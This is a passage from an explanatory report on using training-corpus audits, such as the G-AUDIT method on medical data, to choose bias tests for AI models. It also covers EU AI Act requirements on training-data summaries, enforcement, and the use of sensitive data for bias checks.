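A model could favour women in a forced-choice hiring test but show the opposite bias in free writing, so a developer who found too few women in the corpus and then ran only the hiring test might conclude that the model needs no further work. It would be safer to run at least two forms of test for each important finding, one of them close to how people will use the product. Guey and colleagues conclude that a single test can detect bias within its own format but can't support a ranking of models.

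### Whether audit-led selection works better

A limited search of preprints found no study comparing tests chosen from a corpus audit with a standard set of tests. The case for using audits to choose tests therefore rests on the correlation between data and models, not on direct evidence that doing so finds more faults for the same money.

The closest work found is on medical data. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that ranks the attributes in a labelled dataset by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how strongly the attribute is related to the label (such as whether a skin lesion is malignant), and on detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or text. Attributes that score high on both become the main targets for later tests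 of the model.

These are some of the results for 25,331 images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image probably stand in for the camera or clinic. The audit was useful here because a standard fairness evaluation by age, sex and skin colour would not have covered them. But dropping the test for skin colour because of skin colour's low utility score would be a mistake. Utility measures whether skin colour helps to predict the label in this dataset, not whether the model is equally accurate for everyone. Drenkow and colleagues make a similar point about a set of medical records in which race and sex had lower utility than clinical specialty. About 95% of the paediatric patients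 in those records were Black and all the obstetrics patients were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

Detectability was also checked against trained models, using records of 34,386 intensive care patients. Across six types of model, its rank correlation with how well an attribute could be recovered from the model was between 0.75 and 0.92. This is good evidence that a data audit can predict what information a model will retain. It doesn't show that choosing tests this way finds more harmful failures. Web corpora also lack the labels that G-AUDIT needs.

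Different ways of choosing evaluations would be fairly easy to compare directly on an open model such as OLMo, whose corpus is public. Researchers could run a pool of 1,000 tests, identify the 100 worst failures, and count how many of them each of three 100-test selections would have included: one based on the audit, one from popular benchmarks, and one chosen at random. To keep the comparison fair, whoever chose the tests would have to do so without seeing the results.

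### What developers publish

Some developers have published audits of their own training data. Díaz and colleagues cite the 2022 paper on PaLM, a Google language model, which analysed how the training data represented gender, race and religion. They also cite What's In My Big Data, an open-source tool from 2023 for running the same analyses on different corpora. The FineWeb analysis is a later example. Such audits are therefore feasible, but these examples don't show how common they are among developers.

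Outsiders can't audit a corpus that a company keeps private, but they can audit a similar public one. Counts from LAION-400M predicted the gender bias of a generator trained on a different collection. If the public corpus suggests a bias, outsiders can test the finished product for it. But a public corpus won't show the effects of the company's own filters, its licensed data, or how often it repeated each source, so finding no sign of a bias there is only weak evidence that the private corpus is free of it.

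### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and their "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable", according to the unofficial copy of *Annex XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The annex doesn't list groups to measure or set an acceptable level of skew. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk (one large enough to affect the whole EU market or society) must also describe their evaluation strategies and results, but the annex doesn't require them to use their findings about the data to guide those evaluations.

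The public sees much less than this, because providers can meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The main exception for data is a public summary of the training content. Providers have had to publish one since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Blankvoort and colleagues searched extensively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

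According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. It could still be somewhat useful to auditors. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of data, or the top 5% for smaller companies. An auditor could collect pages from the listed domains and examine which groups and associations appear in them. This would be a rough guide, because the auditor wouldn't know which pages were kept after filtering or how much weight each domain had in training.

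The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

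Stricter duties will apply to high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. Their providers will have to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The Digital Omnibus amendment delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

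The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes some bias checks easier. Auditors often need sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or religion, to check whether a system treats groups differently. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases. The new rules extend this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They can use the data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, the regulation states that the permission creates no duty to look for bias.

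A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model usually can't inspect the pretraining corpus. The amended Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its duties. That agreement could include the results of a corpus audit, which would help the company decide what to test in its tool. The Act doesn't specifically require these results, so the company would have to ask for them.
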